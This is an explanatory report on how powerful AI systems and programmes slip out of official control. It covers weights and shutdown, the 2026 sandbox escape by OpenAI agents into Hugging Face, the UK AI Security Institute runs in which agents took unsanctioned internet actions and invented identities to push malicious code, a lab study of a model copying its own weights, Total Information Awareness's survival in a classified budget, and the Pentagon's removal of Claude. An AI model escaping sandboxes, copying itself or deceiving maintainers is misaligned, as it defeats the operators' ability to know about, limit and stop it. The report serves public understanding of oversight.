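# Powerful AI Systems That Leave Official Control: Secret Continuation, Leaks, Theft and Escape

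## What official control is and how it is lost

An AI system is under official control when the authority responsible for it knows what the system is doing, decides who may use it and can stop it. For a commercial chatbot, that authority is usually the company that trained the model, acting within legal limits. For a military or intelligence programme, it is the ministry that runs the programme and, above the ministry, the legislature that funds it and can forbid it.

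Three tests settle whether an authority still has control, and they apply equally to a spy agency's database, a leaked file and a group of software agents:

1. Does the authority know what people are doing with the system, and what the system itself is doing?
2. Can the authority decide who uses it?
3. Can the authority stop it, everywhere it is running and soon enough to matter?

An authority can fail one test and pass another. A company that finds an intruder using its model has failed the second, but it still passes the third if it can close the account in minutes. A failure of knowledge tends to cause other failures, though, because nobody orders a halt to something they believe has already ended. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on military uses, gives a hypothetical example: an operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect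 shipments and the main screen confirms the order, but a subordinate piece of software keeps changing shipments through a separate service. Under the article's standard, accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain such actions within the time the mission requires, and a failure can be established without proving that the machine intended to defy anyone.

Official control is lost in three ways. People may continue a programme after being ordered to stop. The US Congress closed the Pentagon's data-mining programme Total Information Awareness in 2003, but parts of the work continued in the secret budget. Someone may also leak or steal the system. In 2023 the weights of Meta's Llama model, which Meta had intended for approved researchers, appeared on the open internet. Finally, the system may act outside the limits its operators set. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing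 broke out of their test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Weights, and where they sit

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets these numbers. Training passes data through layers of simple connected units and slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the model makes a mistake. General-purpose models have billions or trillions of weights. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the finished weights gets the product of that spending and can use it without the training data or the training chips.

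A stored copy of the weights is a set of files that does nothing by itself. It can sit on a disk for years, and it is about as easy to duplicate as any other files of that size. A running copy is the same set of numbers loaded into the memory of chips that are computing answers with them. People can start any number of running copies from one stored copy. This matters for the third test because even if an authority shuts down every running copy, somebody with a stored copy could start the system again.

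Running a large model is much harder than storing one. Developers commonly keep each weight in two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external disk. But to get answers at a useful speed, an operator has to hold all the weights in fast memory beside the processors, because every word of output takes billions of multiplications with them. A single data-centre chip has roughly 80 to 300 gigabytes of such memory, so the model needs between 7 and 25 chips, with fast links between them and enough electricity and cooling to run them. An ordinary computer's main processor would be far too slow because it does far fewer calculations at once. Operators can reduce the memory needed by storing each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. Small models run on a laptop, so hardware is a serious obstacle mainly for a thief with a frontier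 model (one of the most capable general models of its day).

The location of the weights also determines who can switch a model off. When a developer serves a model from its own computers, users send requests and get answers back, and the weights never leave. The developer can log the requests, close an account, correct a fault for everybody at once or shut down the service. A download puts the weights on machines that the developer does not own and cannot see. Bengio and colleagues say, without much qualification, that no one can recall the weights after that. Hosting sites can take the files down, which hinders casual misusers, but a determined person will find another copy or use one saved earlier. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. The built-in safeguards are weaker too, because whoever holds the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses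 harmful requests.

Some developers deliberately give up control by publishing open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. They do this so that researchers without large budgets can study the models and users can process sensitive data on their own machines. A leak also gives outsiders copies of the weights, but without the developer's consent.

### Agents and test environments

A chatbot responds to questions and instructions, whereas Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) describes an agent as software that performs tasks independently on a user's behalf. The model inside an agent still only produces output such as text. Other software reads that text, carries out any command in it (open this page, run this program) and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. This loop can run for hours without a person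 looking at it.

An agent can act in one place while its weights stay in another. *On the Loose* (2026), by the American think tank FAI, says that in the July breach the agents reached the public internet and Hugging Face's networks while their weights kept running on OpenAI's own machines. Once OpenAI knew about the breach, it could stop the agents by shutting down those machines. If a model's weights have been copied elsewhere, the developer can't stop the copies this way. Even a prompt shutdown does not undo what an agent has already done. In one of Anthropic's tests, according to Hindustan Times, the company's model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed.

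The worse case is an agent that copies its own weights to outside computers and keeps itself running there. This would be both an escape and a leak, and the developer could no longer shut the agent down. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied code and weights that the researchers had presented as its own to new servers. Their February 2026 report also notes that models could not yet reliably complete key steps of this process in the real world, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. That finding is based on models older than those involved in the summer's incidents, so it is weak reassurance about current models.

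Developers train and test agents in sandboxes, which are sets of computers meant to have no contact with the outside. This isolation can fail if the software has a flaw or the settings are wrong. OpenAI's agents got out through a vulnerability in another vendor's software, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*. Hindustan Times reports that between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which models under evaluation had internet access by mistake. Testers also have good reason to remove some protections themselves. For example, a filter that blocks hacking requests would keep them from measuring how well a model can hack.

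A cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, shows that the question is a practical one in 2026. The institute reported in August that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to win approval, but a human maintainer refused it. Hindustan Times reports 19 recorded actions in total, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had allowed internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were off, so the rate cannot be assumed to apply to ordinary use. The institute also found no resulting harm. It did reasonably well on the third test, because it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July. It did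 less well on the first test, because it was alerted only by the traffic, when data was already moving. Few organisations that use agents watch them as closely as a testing institute does.

### What researchers mean by "loss of control"

In the research literature, "loss of control" has several meanings, all narrower than the loss of official control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) limits the term to scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose systems any longer and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition described "hypothetical future scenarios" with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition keeps that last phrase in its glossary and still calls the scenarios hypothesised. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the report's definition because this high bar reserves the term for catastrophic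 cases, which need a different kind of response from everyday failures.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts. In September 2026 the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face breach, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief defines loss of control as a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct ...". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

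The two definitions differ mainly over recovery. If operators stop a runaway system after three days at moderate cost, they never lost control of it under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Under the panel's definition, they may well have lost control for those three days. They may even lack control of a system that has done nothing wrong so far, because "reliably" describes an ability rather than an event. The panel applies this reasoning to the summer's agents and finds that the fact that someone stopped them does not assure that humans can keep control of more capable ones. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

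Much of the public argument over whether AI has already escaped control depends on which definition people use. The Hugging Face breach does not meet the stricter one, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had that breach in mind when he told an audience in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Hindustan Times, which reports his remarks, also cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents and counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. Because the count can be none or about eleven a day depending on the definition, the term is not much use for comparing cases, which is one reason to ask the three narrower questions instead.

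The other reason is that both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the UN panel are concerned with systems that escape human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes control that people give up passively, or lose by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, but in these cases too the AI ends up outside human control. A programme that officials continue in secret remains under human direction. Engineers maintain it, analysts use its results, and a manager could probably have it turned off. But it is not under the direction of the body entitled to oversee it, which believes the work has ended. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour "in a desired way", without specifying whose wishes count. Official control depends on whose wishes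 count, and a statute, budget or contract usually settles that. A secret programme may do everything its operators want and still fail the first test, in which case the legislature has a legal power to stop it but can hardly use that power in practice.

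## Total Information Awareness: closed by Congress, continued in the secret budget

In January 2002, four months after the attacks of 11 September, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for the Pentagon's more speculative research, opened an Information Awareness Office. Its head was John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had lost his job as President Reagan's national security adviser over the Iran-Contra affair. The office's central project was Total Information Awareness (TIA), a prototype network that let analysts from different agencies search huge collections of records for signs of a planned attack. Poindexter assumed that a plot would leave traces in visa applications, car rentals, airline tickets and card payments. Each trace might look innocent alone, but software might recognise the combination.

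People also used the name loosely for everything the office did. *Total Information Awareness Programs* (Belasco, 2003), a study for members of Congress, lists 16 research efforts for which DARPA requested $137.5 million in fiscal 2003. Only $10 million of that was for joining the pieces into one system. Another $53 million was for data mining, and the rest was for machine translation, protection of military computers, war games and other aids for senior officials.

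People would now call several of these efforts machine learning, in which software picks up statistical patterns from examples. They included speech recognition, translation, and the identification of people at a distance by face or gait. The most contentious was Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, a group of 18 projects for finding connections among people, places and events. The Associated Press report *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) describes how David Jensen, one of the program's researchers, worked with a film database and wrote software to predict whether a film would earn more than $2 million in its opening weekend. Poindexter's staff liked this work because the film data, like counterterrorism data, linked people, organisations and events. Other parts of TIA involved little or no learning. Genoa II, for example, was a set of tools that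 helped teams of analysts and officials reason together about a threat.

### Why it caused alarm

In November 2002 the *New York Times* columnist William Safire warned readers that every purchase, website visit and bank deposit they made would go into a government dossier. DARPA denied that it intended this. In May 2003 it changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the programme's name, and the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) stated that the tests used only lawfully obtained intelligence or invented data. But as Belasco points out, lawfully obtained intelligence includes some information about Americans, and a full test of the software might need real records with all their errors.

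Innocent people also had reason to fear the software's mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 terrorists live among 290 million people (the FBI once put the number of al-Qaeda members in the United States at 5,000, which others later dismissed as too high). A system that judges 99 per cent of both groups correctly will find 4,950 of the terrorists, but it will also flag about 2.9 million innocent people, so only about one flag in 590 will be right. DARPA replied that it would not search everyone's records blindly. Analysts would first write templates of possible attacks, and the system would name a suspect only after several separate checks. This could reduce false alarms, but nobody had shown by how much. A card company can improve its fraud detector by comparing the results with billing records, but terrorist attacks are too rare for a similar comparison.

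Complaints from three senators prompted the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General to audit the program. Its report, *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), criticised DARPA for developing the technology without assessing the effects on privacy. The auditors were concerned about what a later user might do with the finished tools, and did not conclude that anyone's privacy had been violated.

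### How section 8131 ended the programme and paid for its parts

Congress first restricted TIA in February 2003, when it passed an amendment by Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon. The amendment required a report on the programme. It also required specific approval before anyone deployed TIA's components or transferred them to another agency, with exceptions for military operations abroad and foreign intelligence. In July the Senate went much further with a defence spending bill, quoted in CBS News' *Senate Targets DoD Spy Program*, that would have barred every part of the federal government from spending money on TIA research. The administration objected that this would take away a potentially important tool against terrorism.

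In September a committee of members from both chambers, called a conference committee, settled the differences between the House and Senate bills and wrote the final text. The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), printed in the Congressional Record, contains this text as section 8131, which has three subsections.

Subsection (a) bans spending money from "this or any other Act" on the Terrorism Information Awareness Program. A proviso exempts one programme, which the section itself authorises and the classified annex describes. The programme covers "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence work against terrorism. The money for these tools is in the National Foreign Intelligence Program, the secret budget that the intelligence agencies shared.

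Subsection (b) allows agencies to deploy the tools only in lawful military operations outside the United States, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted "wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens". An agency could therefore use them on an American in Paris or a Frenchman in Chicago, but not on an American in Chicago. The limit applies to "deployment or implementation", not to research. The line between research and deployment was already blurred, because DARPA had been testing TIA inside an Army intelligence centre, where analysts were working on real threats.

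Subsection (c) defines the banned programme broadly, so an agency could not get round the ban by renaming a project or moving it to another office. The definition covers TIA under either name, "any successor program" anywhere in the federal government, and the individual components that DARPA had developed.

Together, the subsections let Congress end the programme and keep funding parts of it. Subsection (c) applies the ban to every component, but the proviso in (a) exempts any that belonged to the programme described in the annex, so those could lawfully continue in an intelligence agency. The public can read the ban and the limits on use, but not the list of what is exempt.

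The conferees openly let another group of projects continue. They ordered Poindexter's office closed immediately but let DARPA keep four of its projects, one on disease surveillance, two on war games and one on automated language processing, and declared that these were "not components of TIA" for the purposes of that section of the bill. According to the inspector general's audit, three of the four had originally been in the programme. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* counts eight surviving projects because it lists the language projects separately, and says DARPA requested $51.2 million for them, out of about $169 million for all TIA programmes in 2004.

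### What a classified annex is

Congress began writing classified annexes in the 1970s, after investigations of abuses by the intelligence agencies had weakened its trust in informal supervision. An annex typically contains tables of funding and staffing for secret programmes, with explanations and instructions. The public statute refers to the annex, which stays in a secure room. Members may read it there, but few do, according to *Classified Legislation* (Rudesill, 2016). Rudesill, a law professor and former Senate budget aide, counted 124 provisions over 36 years that could reasonably be read as giving such annexes legal force, and he cites the replacement for TIA as an example.

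How far an annex binds the executive is disputed. Bush (2003), in *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, objected to "secret law". He argued that this annex accompanied the act but was not part of it, and said he would treat the references to it, including the one in section 8131, as "advisory in effect". Taken literally, this let the executive decide what the exempt programme contained, within the public limits in (b). In practice, annexes may bind the executive more than Bush's statement implies. Years later, a congressional intelligence aide told Secrecy News (*ODNI*) that the executive follows the instructions in the annexes to intelligence bills, even those that lack the force of law.

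### What moved, and where

In February 2004, five months after the vote, Sniffen reported that some of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence offices. People who knew the contracts told him that the surviving projects included some of the 18 on link discovery. Congressional officials would not tell him which projects had moved and which had ended.

Sniffen also described the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which funded research for all the US intelligence agencies. Its eight technologists worked from the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, at Fort Meade in Maryland. ARDA had a website but no entry in the government's official directory, and its budget was secret. In September 2002 it awarded $64 million in contracts for a data-mining programme of its own, and at least six of the contractors had also worked for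 Poindexter. Congress left that programme alone, as Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) pointed out in the week of the vote.

National Journal (2006) reported that two important TIA projects had moved to ARDA. One was the prototype system, the architecture that tied the other tools together. Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm in Virginia, had won a $19 million contract in late 2002 to build it. After Congress withdrew the money, Brian Sharkey, an executive at the firm who had helped Poindexter propose TIA, told subcontractors by email that "a new sponsor has come forward". The sponsor was ARDA, and the work was renamed Basketball. Another employee reminded colleagues to describe TIA as terminated.

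The other project was Genoa II, which became Topsail. In October 2005 SAIC, the defence contractor that owned Hicks, received a $3.7 million contract for Topsail.

The reporter, Shane Harris, had inside sources, but unclassified papers also supported much of his account. A Defense Department document from fiscal 2004 called Basketball, the new name for the TIA prototype, a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system", and its full description matched the wording of the 2002 TIA contract. The press release about Topsail, the new name for Genoa II, repeated the old description of Genoa II almost word for word.

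*National Journal* concluded that TIA had been "stopped in name only", and Harris told Democracy Now!, in *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*, that the two projects made up most of what TIA had been. That may be right about the design, since the prototype was the core of the system, but it seems inconsistent with the budget. In Belasco's figures for 2003, the integration work and the Genoa projects come to $17 million, about an eighth of the office's total. Some contractors lost money when the programme closed. Doug Lenat, whose company Cycorp had worked on it, told Sniffen that the closure had left the company with a seven-figure budget shortfall. By February 2006 an Air Force spokesman was describing Topsail as "in the process of being canceled due to lack of funds".

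The privacy tools may have fared worse than the search tools. DARPA had been researching audit trails that would record who searched for what, ways of hiding names until an analyst had permission to see them, and strict access controls. The Pentagon had told Congress in its report that TIA's suitability for use would depend heavily on this work. *National Journal* reported that the privacy technology in the prototype "may have been discontinued or scaled back" after the move to ARDA. No document settles the matter. If the report is right, the ban weakened the privacy protections meant to address the alarm over TIA, while the search tools that had caused it survived.

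### Whether it "continued in secret"

The decision to continue was public. On 25 September 2003, before the vote, Daniel Inouye, the senior Democrat on defence spending, told the Senate that the conferees had found "some classified elements that are related to this program" and had agreed to let that effort go on (Congressional Record, 2003). CBS News' *Pentagon Terror Spy Lab Closed* reported that week that Ted Stevens, the Republican chairman of the Appropriations Committee, had already said the agreement moved the surveillance programme out of DARPA without eliminating it. Even Senator Ron Wyden's *Congress to Eliminate "Total Information Awareness"* (2003), a press release celebrating the closure, mentioned that intelligence agencies could still use TIA technology for foreign intelligence. But the government kept secret which projects had survived, their new names, their funding and who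 ran them.

There is a reasonable case that the transfer was ordinary oversight, and it was not a plot against Congress. A legislature can oversee secret programmes only by trusting a few people with the details. Here those people were the members and staff of the committees with access to the annex, who reviewed the work, funded part of it and could have cut the money the next year. The main public objection had been that the government would spy on Americans at home, and the conferees answered it with a limit on use in the public text. Wyden, who had led the campaign, said he was satisfied.

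Critics can reply that most of Congress had no real chance to judge the exception. The conference had finished the whole bill in two hours. The House approved it by 407 votes to 15 before Inouye gave his explanation, and the Senate followed by 95 to 0, according to Voteview's *108th Congress > Senate > Vote 364* (2003). The bill was a $368.7 billion wartime defence budget, and a member who disliked one proviso could hardly vote against paying soldiers in Iraq. Inouye's phrase "classified elements" also did not prepare anyone for what happened to the prototype, because TIA at DARPA had not been classified, as Harris pointed out. Poindexter gave speeches about it, and privacy groups had used freedom of information law to obtain a list of its projects. The closure therefore moved part of an open programme into a secret budget, where such speeches and information requests were not possible. Steven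 Aftergood, who tracked government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, told Sniffen that the whole action looked "like a shell game".

The critics have the stronger argument, although no one has shown that the transfer broke the law. Congress kept a rule against using the tools on Americans at home, but the public and most members of Congress could no longer check whether the agencies obeyed it.

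Even Wyden, whose seat on the Senate Intelligence Committee gave him a role in overseeing such work, could find out little about it in public. At an open hearing in February 2006, he asked whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, said he did not know, although his office was about to take over ARDA. Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, also said he did not know. General Michael Hayden, Negroponte's deputy and until recently the head of the NSA, said he would like to answer in closed session. Harris took this to mean yes, which is plausible but only a guess. The committee may have learned the answer in private that afternoon.

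### What remains unknown

By the time of that hearing, the NSA was under attack for intercepting the calls and emails of people in the United States without warrants. An obvious suspicion was that it had used TIA's tools to sort through what it collected, and some evidence supports this. The inspector general's audit lists the NSA among the agencies taking part in TIA experiments or planning to, and Tom Armour, who had managed Genoa II, told *National Journal* that ARDA was interested in technology for analysing large volumes of phone and email traffic. But the documents Harris obtained do not show that anyone used the tools for domestic surveillance. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, said the NSA had not done so as part of his research, and that he could not speak for what it did outside TIA. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny anything.

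Harris could follow Basketball only to September 2004, when its funding for that year ended, and could not establish whether work continued. The public also does not know which of the link-discovery projects survived or how much money the annex gave them. Rudesill wrote in 2016 that no classified annex had ever been published, even in redacted form. Without the 2003 annex, outsiders cannot compare the programme that Congress exempted with the projects that ARDA received, so they cannot tell whether Basketball and Topsail fell under the exception or the ban.

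## Project Maven and the order to remove Claude from the Pentagon

Project Maven, like Total Information Awareness, began because the Pentagon was collecting more material than its analysts could examine. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team to apply machine learning to drone video. The team wanted software that could pick out objects such as vehicles and people, so analysts would not have to watch every hour of footage. Google supplied some of the technology. After its role became public in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter of protest, and in June the company told its staff it would not renew the contract.

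Google could end its own part in Maven, but it had no say over whether the project continued. Other contractors took up the work, and one of them, the data-analysis company Palantir, came to run the platform now called the Maven Smart System. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted to keep the project but get rid of one supplier, Anthropic, whose model Claude had become part of Maven.

Maven is now the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence and other data, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Analysts use it to find and sort satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then processed this material, for example to identify possible targets, and officials often used the technology to prepare the one-page briefs sent up the chain of command. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In February 2026 it was still the only AI model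 in the military's classified systems, according to Axios reporting cited in ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*.

### Who oversees a classified military AI system

Most of the checks on such a system happen inside the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes them in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over its exclusion. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. Cloud companies and the department then test each new version of Claude before anyone may use it in operations. The department's chief information officer can order a product off its networks, and the Secretary of Defense has authority over all of these offices.

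Congress oversees the department mainly through its committees on armed services, appropriations and intelligence. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* reports that the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote to the senior Republicans and Democrats on these committees when he acted against Anthropic. The law he used required him to explain which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. Judge Lin found that he had sent six identical notices without this explanation.

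The public can usually learn a contract's value, what officials choose to announce and what insiders tell reporters. Much of the rest is secret, like the classified annex that funded what was left of Total Information Awareness. In this case the public learned more than usual because Anthropic sued and the government filed its full administrative record on the public docket. But that record covers why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and contains little about how the military used Claude.

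The military used a special version of Claude called Claude Gov, and Anthropic's role ended when it handed the model to the department or a main contractor. After that, according to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic's limits on military use were therefore contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. Only the Pentagon and its contractors could pass the three tests of control for the copies already on military systems.

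### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

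Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

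The Pentagon mainly argued that the law and military commanders should determine how a weapon or tool is used, and that its supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. If so, a commander might have to wait for the company's answer in the middle of an operation. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits themselves. Michael also worried about contractors. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he later said on television that the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons and could not use a product whose terms excluded weapons development.

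The two sides disagreed most deeply about what a promise to obey the law protects against. A new kind of surveillance may be lawful only because no legislature has considered it, and the promise then offers little protection. It is reasonable in principle to leave such gaps to Congress, since nobody elected Anthropic to close them, but Congress would need to be able to find out how a classified system is being used.

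On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to the military, even though the second implied that the military needed it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

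### The order of 27 February and the designation

At 3.47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He said the company would continue to serve the military for "no more than six months". He also barred any business that worked with the military from commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for this ban. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), issued the same day, said the company had not yet heard directly from the department or the White House.

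Official documents date the designation to 3 March, though reports variously give February, 3 March, 4 March and 5 March. Hegseth announced it on 27 February and signed the formal determination on 3 March, which is also the date on his letter to Anthropic. The company received the letter on 4 March, as its chief executive confirmed the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), adding that the designation applied only to Claude's use directly in the department's contracts. The 5 March date probably comes from Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), which carried the Pentagon's public confirmation that day.

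The department's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. Judge Lin dates this order to 5 March and the appeals court in Washington to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The Pentagon also allowed exemptions from the deadline in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", for work that directly supported national security operations and had no workable alternative. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* describes the memo that set these terms. It was signed by the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and may be the same document as the removal order. A unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk and get approval from senior leaders. The memo prioritised removing Claude from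 the most sensitive systems, including those connected with nuclear weapons and missile defence. The Pentagon confirmed that the memo existed but would not say more, so outsiders do not know how many units applied or how many succeeded.

On 28 February, the day after the order, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Reuters reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support its operations in the war, and a second Reuters report, in Military Times, found Claude still in use on 19 March "despite the blacklisting". This use did not breach the order, as that phrase might suggest, because both posts of 27 February had allowed six more months of use. Relying on Claude in a war may still be inconsistent with calling its maker a threat to national security.

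### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had made his designation under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it under each law in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

The first law, section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the designation under this law, together with the posts by Trump and Hegseth. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and held that permanent relief was appropriate. She found that the law was aimed at covert sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.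 The department's rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

The judge relied heavily on the government's behaviour, which she concluded did not fit a real fear of sabotage. In a court declaration of 17 March, Michael called it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from future updates. He had called the company an unacceptable threat in a memo on 2 March, but two days later he emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". The government was also working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities.

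The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Challenges under this law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case because it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

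On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. It held that the law did not require a bad motive, because what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail.

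The majority also saw no retaliation, because it thought Hegseth had acted over the refused contract term, not Anthropic's advocacy. Judge Lin had found the opposite. She had also held that the department owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, found no real consideration of milder measures in the record, and concluded that the department's procedural errors were not harmless. The majority rejected the company's due process claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a law-firm article in Mondaq, explains that the majority also accepted that no milder measure was available and treated the department's failure to follow the 2018 law's advance procedures as harmless. Both rulings can still stand, since they concern separate designations under different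 laws. The courts are closer on the technical facts than their results suggest. By the time of the appeal, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority relied on the company's control over training and on possible updates.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but it cannot forbid contractors to use Claude elsewhere. The Commerce Department's brief export controls on two Anthropic models in June were a separate measure.

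Both courts were deciding whether the Pentagon was allowed to remove Claude. Neither had any reason to ask whether it had actually done so.

### Why removal was slow

Civilian agencies moved quickly to drop Claude. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended it on its shared AI platform on the day of Trump's post. The personnel office blocked access the same day, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks. The Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. An agency whose staff use a model through a web page or an app can cut it off by changing settings, with little disruption to their work.

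The Pentagon's first difficulty was finding everything it had to remove. Claude had reached the military largely through other companies' platforms, and some contractors had built it into their own products or used it to write their software. The department ordered contractors to assess and report how far they depended on Anthropic, which suggests it had no complete list. Those contractors had their own suppliers, and Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer quoted by Financial Express, said most vendors would find it really hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. A firm might not know, for example, whether its software contained open-source code from the company.

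Engineers then had to rebuild what they found. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that the platform used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A workflow is a series of automated tasks in which each step uses the result of the one before. A replacement model may interpret an instruction differently or format its answer in a way the next step cannot read, so engineers have to retest the whole series. One source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Military developers also stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

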